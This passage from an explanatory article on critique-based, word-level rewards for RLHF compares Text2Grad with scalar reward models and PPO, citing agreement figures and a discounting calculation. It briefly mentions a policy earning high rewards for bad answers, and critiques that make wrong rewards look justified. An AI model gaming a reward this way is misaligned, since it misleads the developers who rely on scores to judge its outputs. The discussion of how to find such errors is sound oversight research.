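For the third row, GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining what was good or bad about the answer. The resulting rewards were worse than a single score on code and AlpacaEval 2. Passage rewards therefore need accurate marks, and the written reasoning seems to help by making them more accurate. Marking more of the text, so that about 70% of the words had a reward instead of 30%, lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196.

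The reward model is much better at finding faults in code than in general answers. In code, 84% of the words it marks as poor are ones that GPT-4o had also marked as poor. In the general question-answering data, only 46% are, and the reward model misses 78% of the words that GPT-4o had marked as poor. This may be why the gain over PPO is clearest in code.

A comparison with ordinary PPO changes both the reward model and the form of the reward, so it can't isolate the value of showing where in an answer each mark applies. One could test that by adding up the marks for each answer and giving the policy only the total. Wang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. With their typical settings, PPO discounts later rewards by about 5% per word, so a mark twenty words before the end carries about 2.8 times as much weight at that point as it would in a total given at the end. The results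 table doesn't include a policy trained on such totals.

A written critique is one way to decide which passages to mark, but passage rewards don't require one. Wu describes Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method that bases its rewards on people's feedback about the relevance, factual accuracy and other qualities of segments of an answer.

### The person who inspects the score

Developers can also read critiques, for instance to find out why a policy is getting high rewards for bad answers. A score of −1.5 for the answer about sunlight doesn't show whether the reward model penalized the wrong distance, the wrong speed or only the answer's short length. In a programming example from *Text2Grad*, a scalar model gives a faulty function −2, while Text2Grad marks the faulty line and explains that the function fails to check both orders of two strings, which a programmer can quickly verify.

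Such examples make it plausible that critiques help people find errors in reward models, but they don't measure how much. Wang and colleagues report that when people checked the annotations, agreement was 82% for general questions, 86% for summaries and 94% for code, which is evidence that the annotations are mostly sensible. To measure how much critiques help, researchers would have to show people the same rewards with and without critiques, and compare how many wrong rewards they find, how many right ones they reject and how long they take.

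The result could be unfavorable to critiques. A fluent explanation can make a wrong reward look justified, and a mistaken one, like CLoud's on the reciprocal problem, can cast doubt on a good reward. Text2Grad's marks are safer to inspect in one respect, because they are the rewards that train the policy, whereas a critique may have had little effect on the score that follows it.
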